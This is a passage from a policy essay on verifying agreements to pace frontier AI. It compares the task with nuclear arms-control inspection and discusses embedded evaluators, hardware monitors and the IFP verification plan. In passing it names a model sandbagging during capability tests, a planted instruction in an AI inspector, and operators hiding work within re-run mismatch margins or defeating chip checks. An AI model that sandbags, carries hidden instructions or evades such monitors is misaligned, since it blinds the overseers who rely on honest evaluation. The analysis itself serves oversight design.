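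They also want companies to publish the figures where misreporting carries a penalty. A company could start with the safety framework it files under SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, and later move to its financial disclosures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives a reason to go beyond the SB 53 framework. Anthropic wrote one for the law alongside its own safety policy, which he takes as evidence that companies will submit one document for the law and follow another.

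The same logs could help an auditor check Amodei's waiting period. The auditor could search for jobs that used the new model and follow the links from those jobs to any research they had started. But the auditor would have to trust the company to name the right model in each entry.

### Proving what ran without showing the model

To check that entry independently, an inspector would have to look at the computation itself, which contains secrets. A developer's most valuable secret is usually its model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. The code, training data and customers' conversations are also confidential. Warhead inspectors had the same problem, and the laboratories addressed it with the information barrier, which reveals only a simple result.

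*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, adapts the idea to data centres. Network taps copy the data that passes between servers. The operator keeps the copies and gives the inspector a hash, a short code calculated from the data that would change if anyone altered the copies. Later the inspector picks some of the copies at random. Computers in a room with no outside connection re-run the work recorded in them and compare the results. Only the outcome of the comparison leaves the room.

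Random selection lets an inspector check only a small share of the records. Suppose a data centre's records cover a million pieces of work and one in a thousand is false. If the inspector checks 3,000, or 0.3 percent, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 percent. The operator commits to the records before knowing which ones the inspector will choose. Similarly, in the Princeton design for verifying warheads, the host prepares its detectors before learning which object each will face.

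But the same computation doesn't always give the same answer. Chips round numbers, so doing the calculations in a slightly different order can change a word. In prototypes described in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, about 1 percent of a model's output changed when it was re-run, even when nobody had cheated. The article raises the concern that a dishonest operator could use that margin to hide other work. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the 1 percent applies to the tokens within each answer, and that an answer from a different model would have far more mismatches.

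The commenter's argument is sound but incomplete. An honest answer of 1,000 tokens should have about 10 mismatches, and if they are independent, the count will usually fall within about 6 of that. An answer with 30 would stand out, but an inspector who checked only the average over a whole data centre might miss it. The remaining risk is small changes spread over many answers, which could carry much less.

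Training is harder to check than answering requests because it takes months, uses thousands of chips at once and has no short output to compare. Inspectors could re-run parts of a training run from saved intermediate versions of the model, but Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem that someone could design code and data that pass this partial check without being what the developer used. A reply in the online discussion of the low-trust design suggests starting with checks on requests and audits of finished models until there are better methods for checking training.

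In principle, the operator could replace the re-run with a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the declared program. The working paper treats this as a fallback to use if the technique matures.

Pachocki's thresholds raise a different problem. In a warhead inspection, the host may try to present a fake warhead as real. Under a limit on capability, a developer would gain by making its model look less capable than it is. It might submit a weaker model for testing, which inspectors could detect by comparing a hash of the model's weights with a hash of the weights in use. The right model might also perform below its ability during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. A hash can't detect sandbagging, which Harack and colleagues list among the open-ended challenges of model evaluation.

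### Monitors that neither side can alter

All these checks depend on equipment in the developer's data centre, which may come from a supplier in a rival country. The most direct approach would be to use the AI chips themselves. Many already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with signed software, and Confidential Computing, which shields data from the rest of the machine while the chip works on it. Baker and colleagues think such features could make chips log what they do for confidential analysis, and that this approach could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method.

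These features usually protect the chip's owner or its customers from outsiders. Under a treaty, the owner might try to defeat them, with plenty of time and physical access. The other government would also have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Kouzes and Fuller's warning about a hidden switch is more serious for AI chips, because the MIT group's warhead circuit had about 500 parts, while a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. Baker and colleagues want a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design. If existing chips proved too insecure, countries might have to replace them.

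A separate device beside the chip avoids some of this, because inspectors can choose a simpler design and add it to chips already in use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure that checks the chip's work against agreed rules. Builders could add it to existing hardware or integrate it into new chips. One worked example counts the operations in a job that runs across many chips, as a limit on the size of training runs would require. The design also includes a procedure for updating the rules, which would be useful as the field changes. Both sides would have to guard that procedure, since anyone who controlled the updates could turn the checks off.

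The low-trust working paper goes further in trying to avoid shared hardware. It separates the fast computers that re-run the work from a few very simple devices that calculate hashes, compare results and control what information gets out. Each side needs to trust only its own simple devices, which follows the laboratories' advice to keep the trusted part simple. Seals and signing keys are still useful, but they aren't the design's only defence.

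Harack and colleagues propose combining narrow-purpose devices in ordinary data centres with a special data centre that both sides have verified. Confidential records would go there, and computers that neither side controlled alone would check them. This resembles the joint construction that the Trilateral Initiative wanted for its plutonium instrument. The special data centre would be a very attractive target for spies, because it would handle both sides' secrets.

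### How ready the instruments are

The table gives the state of each instrument at the end of 2026. Several exist, but nobody has adapted them to check an agreement.

| Instrument | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Intelligence gathering and satellite images | Deployed, mainly for other purposes |
| Export licences and shipment reports | Deployed by the United States; no shared international count |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Familiar from other fields and ready to set up |
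| Security features in chips | Deployed to protect data; only designed as a check on a chip's owner |
| Network taps | Only designed, including the method for analysing what they record |
| Power meters and other sensors | Basic meters deployed; the method for turning readings into compute only designed |
| Re-running a model's answers | Prototyped |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Only designed, with unsolved problems |
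| Disclosure and audit of compute | Only designed |
| Perplexity | OpenAI uses it internally; no shared test |
| Data centre that both sides have verified | Only designed |

Baker and colleagues conclude that people-based methods could give some assurance quickly, but that a determined state could probably get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Their study, a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, drew on published work and 18 interviews with experts. They found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified, but turning such answers into working instruments can take years. The AVNG took more than seven years from contract to demonstration, even though the physics was already well understood.

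Baker and colleagues' case for confidence depends on having six layers. If each had an even chance of missing a violation and they were independent, all six would miss it only 1.6 percent of the time. But they describe the layers as only "largely" independent. A state that could keep its staff quiet might defeat whistleblower programmes and interviews together. Most of the technical layers need secure computers to analyse the data they collect, so a flaw in those computers could affect several layers at once. If the three people-based layers always failed together, and so did the three technical ones, but the two groups were independent of each other, the chance of missing the violation would be 25 percent.

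Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about timing. They rated how well several kinds of agreement could be verified in 2025 and how well they might be verified after five years of serious effort. They judged that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common goal, and that rules on the computing done in data centres could not yet be verified but could be after five years. The rating for an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies rose from "no" to "maybe". The rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons rose only from "very limited" to "limited", because weapons are mobile and secret.

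They based these ratings on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Besides training spread over many sites, they assumed that better algorithms would quickly let the same amount of compute do more, and that intelligence agencies and armed forces would use AI for sensitive work that treaties might have to cover. Their conclusion is therefore harder to dismiss than one that assumed a cooperative world. It still depends on "serious effort", and much of the equipment doesn't exist. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends that a coordinating body arrange to build one fully verifiable data centre, which would at least show what works.

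The timetable may also be too slow for the rules it is meant to support. Five years of work from 2025 would end in 2030, but Pachocki thinks AI could help find fundamental improvements in training methods as soon as 2027.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

Baker (2023) made the most detailed comparison with nuclear verification. He studied rules on training models with large numbers of specialised chips, and concluded that with enough preparation the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those governments had already managed. Nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Declaring data centres should be no more sensitive. By his rough calculations, inspecting large-scale AI development would cost about the same as nuclear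 inspections or less, provided that developers couldn't get round the rules by using ordinary consumer chips.

Baker also found that the strongest nuclear verification system of each kind had no known major failures. The record includes only a few known attempts at serious violations, and others may have gone undetected. But these systems caught the cheating they are known to have faced, and each grew out of a weaker one. Inspections covered research reactors before power stations, and medium-range missiles before long-range ones. He therefore recommends starting AI verification with an incomplete system whose powers governments can quickly extend.

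The comparison with nuclear materials works best for chips. Like plutonium and enriched uranium, chips are hard to make, necessary for the dangerous activity and useful for peaceful ones. Inspectors can list them, seal a room full of them and check later that none is missing. Nuclear material is easier to find because it emits radiation, but chips come from a few factories, which can record each one before shipping it.

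Digital work has one advantage over nuclear testing, because an inspector can re-run a recorded computation as often as needed but can't repeat the same explosion to check its yield. Cryptography can also protect a record from later alteration, as it did for Sandia's seismic data. Harack and colleagues note that the internet already depends on this kind of verification worldwide.

Remote monitoring works much less well for checking what the chips are doing. An underground nuclear test shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but training a forbidden model gives off heat and uses electricity just as serving customers does. Anthropic says it has delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A satellite could not confirm this, because the company's chips can be just as busy with other work. A finished model is also a file that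 someone can copy to another country. Inspectors watched missiles being destroyed under the INF Treaty, but inspectors of an AI agreement could never be sure that they had seen the last copy of a model deleted.

A limit on compute would also become outdated as algorithms improve, because a given ability takes less compute to reach. If the compute needed halved every year, the limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level in three years to keep the same effect. The IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium may be too high, as its critics say, but the physics behind it doesn't change. Developers can also add ability after training, which a rule that counted only training compute would miss. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that on some tests, models that reason at length before answering did as well as models with ten times the training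 compute.

There is no agreed unit to replace compute. Seismologists and weapons scientists argued for years about how to measure explosions in kilotons, but they agreed on what a kiloton was. Nobody has a comparable definition of a capability, and Dean and Larsen deliberately leave theirs loose. Baker and colleagues point out that even perfect verification of a technical rule wouldn't show whether the rule had reduced the danger. The 150-kiloton cap negotiated in 1974 had the same limitation, since it did little to stop the arms race, but it at least meant the same thing in 1990.

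The 1974 treaty took 16 years to enter into force, and the inspectors at Votkinsk could rely for years on the same 20-centimetre difference between two missiles. But an AI agreement would need new thresholds, new tests and probably new instruments every year or two. Devices with updatable rules would make this technically easier, but the parties would have to agree on each update. If they couldn't, the devices would keep enforcing a limit set for older models.

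## AI developers as builders of tools that would bind them

If governments agree to limit the pace of AI development, they will probably need the companies they are limiting to help build the verification instruments. Those companies run the data centres that inspectors would examine, and their staff know training runs firsthand. Some of the companies have said they want to help. The weapons laboratories were in a similar position, and they built good instruments while often arguing against the treaty that would have limited them most.

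### What the companies have said

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described how AI systems were taking over the work of developing AI. They thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced work, and promised that the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, would help build the systems that a credible pause would need. These systems would let developers check that others around the world had stopped or slowed, and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. Anthropic expected that it would then slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

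The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the company made this promise "without being more specific". It also reported that OpenAI had argued for a different approach the day before.

Favaro and Clark acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, that their inputs have many ordinary uses, and that a developer who kept going while others paused could take the lead. An agreement would also have to define what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. They cited the INF Treaty as evidence that verification can work for complex technologies, but said that verification systems took decades to build and that AI developers don't have that long.

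The American INF equipment at Votkinsk was fully working about seven years after Sandia's first studies of factory gates. Soviet consent to on-site inspection took longer; the superpowers had already argued about it before the 1963 treaty. Engineers can save time by starting before anyone asks for the equipment, as Sandia did, but they can do much less about consent.

In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In an August report, the Institute for Progress (IFP) identified three claims behind the request: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to pace is a good response. The letter didn't give a specific justification for any of them. IFP found some evidence for the first claim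 and thought the other two plausible but hard to measure.

IFP also lists company leaders who have publicly suggested they would support managing the pace of AI: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind. Their support is politically useful but doesn't commit any company to build anything.

Anthropic's next commitment was more definite. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. He called the evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Under his proposal, companies in democratic countries would then agree on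 safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

By the end of November, Amodei described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", although he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. The June essay had said that Anthropic expected to pause under certain conditions. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since the conditions may never arise, but they call for different verification instruments. During a complete pause, any large training run is a violation. Under a pacing agreement, some training continues, so an inspector has the harder job of measuring how much is happening and what it is for.

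The weapons laboratories also helped more readily with limits that let testing continue than with a complete ban. The comparison is only partly fair to Amodei, because he mainly cites the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states will build it first, whereas the laboratories' leaders often relied mainly on doubts about verification.

A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). There is no agreed way to measure this gap, so OpenAI would have to help develop the measure used to limit its own systems.

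### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's June essay didn't name any existing tool that could verify a pause. In August, IFP judged that none of the technologies for verifying how AI chips are used was mature, and that most of the promising ones did not yet have working prototypes. It added that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. That is about three times the size of the team that started the safeguards programme at Los Alamos in the 1960s.

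Giving outsiders access was much quicker than building instruments. Anthropic made its commitment in September, and by 15 October it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Outside evaluators are supposed to review this material and publish their conclusions.

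According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

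Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

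The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

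Embedded evaluators act as an information barrier, since they see the secrets and release only a conclusion. Unlike a machine that shows a green light, they can ask new questions and follow up odd answers. They could probably confirm whether a company had delayed a training run, which a satellite can't do. But a reader who can't see the evidence can't judge how large their error might be. The US National Academies panels that studied classified evidence on the test ban had the same problem, though their members were not working in a weapons laboratory on terms that the laboratory had negotiated.

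Independence is the weakest part of the arrangement. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open. Experts also pointed out that the companies choose their own reviewers. Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's proposed industry rules would include a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. This would address much of the criticism, but until such a system exists, a company that dislikes its evaluators can look for others.

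This kind of evaluation is also domestic. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust six people from an American non-profit who work in an American company's office, and the US government would have as little reason to trust a Chinese equivalent. An international agreement would need either inspectors from both sides, who would see the other side's secrets, or instruments that both sides trusted.

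Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business. On 3 December officials met the signatories to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will set up internal controls. By the end of January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each aims to have its independent board members meet to review its compliance.

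The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They are a reasonable response to the incidents of 2026, but they have little to do with the pace of AI development. A company could meet all these deadlines while training its next model as fast as its chips allowed. The accord could still help verification later, because auditors who know a company's systems would be better able to check its use of compute.

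### The Institute for Progress plan

IFP's August report has the most detailed plan among these proposals for getting instruments built. IFP argues that a law backed by penalties might be enough to enforce limits inside the United States without new technology, but that an international agreement made today would need intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down whole data centres. Without better instruments, pacing could therefore become "a euphemism for pausing".

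The plan centres on an AI Verification Consortium, to be led jointly by industry and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The consortium would decide which properties of a workload the inspectors need to check and by when, give grants to technical teams, and tell diplomats what is possible. IFP says a philanthropic body could do much of this alone, but thinks the government could bring rival companies together, say which measurements an agreement would need, and give other countries more confidence that the results would be usable.

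The immediate shortage is hardware for testing verification devices. One modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and a good cluster for developing prototypes perhaps tens of millions. If AI and cloud companies donated equipment to shared test sites, researchers could tamper with verification devices and break them, which a university team can't do in a data centre where it rents time.

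Some problems are specific enough for a prize. IFP suggests prizes for using power readings and similar signals to identify what kind of job a cluster is running, and for producing cryptographic proofs about AI workloads more quickly. Anyone could enter, and the organisers would pay only for a solution.

IFP also proposes a larger contest in which the participants try to cheat. Teams from companies, government institutes or elsewhere would submit verification systems, and judges would pick the best. Each winning team would get a small cluster with a power supply under one megawatt and run real AI work on it under a mock agreement with the other winners. Teams could win prizes for breaking the agreement without being caught and for proving that another team had broken it.

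Field Test 34, in which the inspectors missed nearly all of the organisers' tampering, shows why it's worth paying people to cheat. The contest would repeat such a trial after each repair. Its main weakness is its small scale, since a megawatt supplies only about 700 H100 chips and the largest training runs use many thousands. A device that works on the small cluster might fail on a large one, where more equipment breaks down and honest operators make more mistakes.

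IFP also suggests an AI inspector, a trusted AI system that would read a company's confidential records, answer only the question specified in the agreement and then wipe its memory. It resembles Brookhaven's CIVET, the warhead detector whose computer kept no data. But the companies under inspection build the most capable AI systems. If one of them supplied the model, the other side would have to rule out a hidden instruction to approve that company's records. That would be hard because researchers understand the inside of a large model much less well than a circuit of 500 parts.

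The plan ends with a series of pilot data centres built for verification, which intelligence agencies and other skilled attackers would try to defeat. In parallel, DARPA, the Pentagon agency formerly called ARPA, would fund working prototypes, and the National Science Foundation would pay for the underlying science. IFP cites Vela as the precedent for the DARPA programme and describes it as a project to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty. ARPA took on Vela in 1959, four years before the treaty existed, which makes it an even better precedent for instruments that no agreement yet requires.

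Vela was also expensive. Its seismic part alone cost about $20 million a year in the 1960s, very roughly $200 million in today's money. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and verification would be only one of CAISI's jobs. Companies and philanthropists would have to cover much of the rest.

### Where the work could be done

AI developers are the obvious place to begin because they have the chips, the staff and the real workloads. They could test a power meter or a logging system in their own data centres, as Los Alamos tested its safeguards instruments on its own plutonium. Money shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, according to UA.News, and a test cluster costing $50 million would take less than a thousandth of that.

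AI companies have little commercial incentive to build these devices, because there is no clear market for them and a company that builds one alone is paying to restrict itself. That company would also tend to measure whatever was easiest to measure or most comfortable to disclose. A rival would be suspicious of the result, much as Russian experts noticed in 1997 that an American list of techniques for checking plutonium contained only American technology.

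Public research programmes can pay people who have no stake in the outcome. Vela's most valuable side effect was that the university seismologists it supported could later challenge both the weapons laboratories and the White House. The disadvantage is that an academic team without a large cluster can't find out how a frontier training run behaves, and companies may be no more willing to show it than the laboratories were to show warheads to physicists without clearances.

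Government programmes can also be secret. An executive order from early June directed agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process (Internet Governance Project, 2026). The results would determine which models count as "covered frontier models", whose developers could give the government access before release. Outside researchers couldn't check a secret benchmark, just as seismologists in the 1980s couldn't check the secret formula that the Air Force used to estimate Soviet yields.

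A consortium's main appeal is that company engineers, government scientists and outside researchers would work on the same equipment. But IFP's version would combine jobs that are better kept separate. The companies leading it would help decide what inspectors can check, distribute research money, make policy recommendations and brief diplomats. They could steer the work towards limits acceptable to them without saying anything false.

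IFP's proposal includes some protection against this. The judges of its contest could come from a panel of technical experts, intelligence agencies would test the pilot data centres by attacking them, and CAISI would write the guidelines on acceptable risk after consulting companies and evaluators. A separate body with its own budget and the right to publish would add further protection if it measured how often the consortium's devices failed. The Office of Technology Assessment did something like this for test-ban seismology.

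### What the nuclear record supports

AI developers' engineers deserve a large role in designing verification instruments because they know which readings would give away a training method and which would show only how many chips were busy. The designers of CORRTEX similarly knew which signals to leave unrecorded. An outsider might design an instrument that revealed too much for any company to accept, or one that a company could easily fool.

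AI developers can also run joint trials. The 1988 experiment, in which American and Soviet teams measured each other's explosions, required both sides to share drawings, agree on procedures and trust strangers with dangerous equipment. Two AI companies could run a smaller version by installing meters in each other's data centres and comparing the readings with the logs. Each host would have to put some false entries in its logs to test whether the other company could detect cheating, which the 1988 experiment did not test.

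The record gives much less support for letting the makers of a verification tool also state its error. The official error figure for CORRTEX was not convincing until outsiders had checked it. Nobody has yet tried the method behind the claim that a compute audit could be accurate to about 6 percent. If developers run the first trials, someone else should design them, publish the failures and calculate the error.

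Deciding how much error is acceptable is a political choice, and the laboratories did the most harm when they presented it as a technical one. An AI company could easily do the same by calling a limit unverifiable because an inspector would miss a cheat who used 5 percent of a data centre's chips. The company can supply evidence about what the cheat could gain from that 5 percent, but it shouldn't decide whether the risk is acceptable.

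### Where the companies differ from the laboratories

The laboratories belonged to the government and had no shareholders, whereas Anthropic now has public shareholders. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and pushback from President Trump as the main obstacles to coordinated pacing. Acting alone can put a company at a large disadvantage. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about a tenth to a quarter of that lead over China. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

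Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after it listed its shares, so having shareholders doesn't make restraint impossible. According to UA.News, it was also moving dozens of engineers from work on capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller-scale internal research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. This legal form permits restraint but doesn't require it, and investors can still sell their shares. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, suggested to Huamani and Chan that people could judge AI companies as they judge airlines, partly by how long they have gone without a crash. Investors would then have a reason to value safety, though they would still need an honest count of each company's accidents.

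In 1995 the weapons laboratories accepted research money in place of nuclear tests, and AI developers might accept a similar bargain. Under IFP's version of pacing, companies that reached a danger threshold would move people and chips from risky research to serving customers, building applications and improving safety, and the official guidelines would include ways to keep the companies commercially viable. Customers would pay for part of this, so it might cost taxpayers less than stockpile stewardship did. The bargain would work less well for a company that expected to earn far more from a much more capable model than from its current customers.

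AI developers also depend on other companies for their most important hardware, whereas Los Alamos handled its own plutonium. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and factories that mostly belong to TSMC of Taiwan make them. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks that nobody could enforce a pause without monitoring the chip supply and putting physical verification devices into it. He says total computing capacity from AI chips has grown by more than 300 percent a year since 2022, which means it more than quadruples each year. At that rate, a register that covered every chip at the start of a year would cover less than a quarter of computing capacity by the end, unless manufacturers kept reporting new chips.

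Nvidia's signature on the White House accord may help, because it brings a chip designer into the same agreement as the developers. Its interests differ from theirs, though. A company that sells chips to everyone may welcome a device that makes its products acceptable to a regulator, but it has little reason to welcome a treaty that reduces chip sales.

No government has yet ordered the instruments. The weapons laboratories had federal sponsors, including a reluctant Energy Department, that paid for verification research years before there was a treaty to use it. AI developers have no such sponsor, and none of their many customers needs this equipment. IFP says that no organisation currently has a mandate to make sure the technology is ready when governments want it.

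Antitrust law is another difference. One federal agency paid for all three American weapons laboratories and could tell them to cooperate. Competing companies that agree to limit their output or delay their products may break antitrust law, even if they mean to reduce a danger. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Joint research on a meter is easier to defend than a joint decision to release models more slowly. But the engineers would have to discuss how many chips each company has and how it uses them, so the companies would want clear legal protection first.

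### The critics

Goldstein lists lack of time as the first obstacle. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. The AVNG took more than seven years. Sandia demonstrated its factory portal in six months, but only because staff had already studied the idea for years. If the companies' forecasts are right, instruments that need new chips will probably arrive too late, but evaluators, better records and devices that clip onto existing equipment might be ready in time.

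He calls China's likely refusal to take part perhaps the greatest barrier, and criticises Anthropic for leaving the country out of its June essay. He thinks a global pause is impossible without Beijing. Amodei's later essays include both coordination with China and continued controls on chip exports. These two policies conflict, because a government trying to keep advanced chips from a country is also asking it to say how many it has, and an honest answer would help that government close gaps in its controls.

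The Internet Governance Project thinks engineers are working on the wrong problem. It argues that governments wouldn't trust each other enough to stop, and wouldn't let foreign states or companies inspect their most advanced systems. Even if cheating could be reliably detected, there would be no way to enforce the rules against a powerful state. The group says it learned this when it tried to promote a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. People knew what such a body should do, but rival states wouldn't commit to it.

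The nuclear record supports part of this objection. The AVNG worked, but no agreement ever used it, and a good device can't make governments want a treaty. The objection about enforcement is weaker, because nobody could have forced the Soviet Union to obey the INF Treaty either. Both sides knew that the United States could respond to a violation by building missiles again, and verification gave each side enough warning to respond. An AI agreement could work the same way only if a cheat couldn't gain a decisive lead before the others noticed and caught up. Since American developers are usually only months ahead of Chinese ones, the warning would have to come within weeks.

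The critics who see a bid to lock out rivals worry about who writes the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, accused Amodei of ignoring the danger that officials with power over AI might misuse it, according to Freedom Bunker. He also said that rules aimed only at companies that can afford large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and then shut out newcomers.

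Rules that apply only to the largest companies would at first leave start-ups alone, which weakens his argument, but a new company would face the burden once it grew large enough to compete. According to The Decoder, Anthropic would review its proposed thresholds at least once a year and eventually base them on capability, since the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall. That makes sense for safety, but it would also bring smaller and smaller companies under rules that the largest had helped to write. If each needed certified meters, evaluators and secure data centres, the fixed costs would hurt a small company much more than a large one.

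Los Alamos's neutron counters are among the most successful verification instruments, and they mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons don't build any. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States keep its own weapons. Many states accepted that arrangement because they thought a world with more nuclear powers would be worse, but several have complained about it ever since. AI developers who build verification tools can expect the same complaint unless the tools apply to their own data centres first and smaller companies and other countries have a say in the design.

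Other critics think the companies' proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, said in a social media post quoted by Common Dreams that such systems should be illegal. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic, by trying to lead the industry on safety, also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence. These arguments give reason to doubt that a developer will choose to measure what would force it to stop. They aren't reasons to refuse the companies' help with verification instruments, though, because a ban would need those instruments as much as a limit on the pace of development would.
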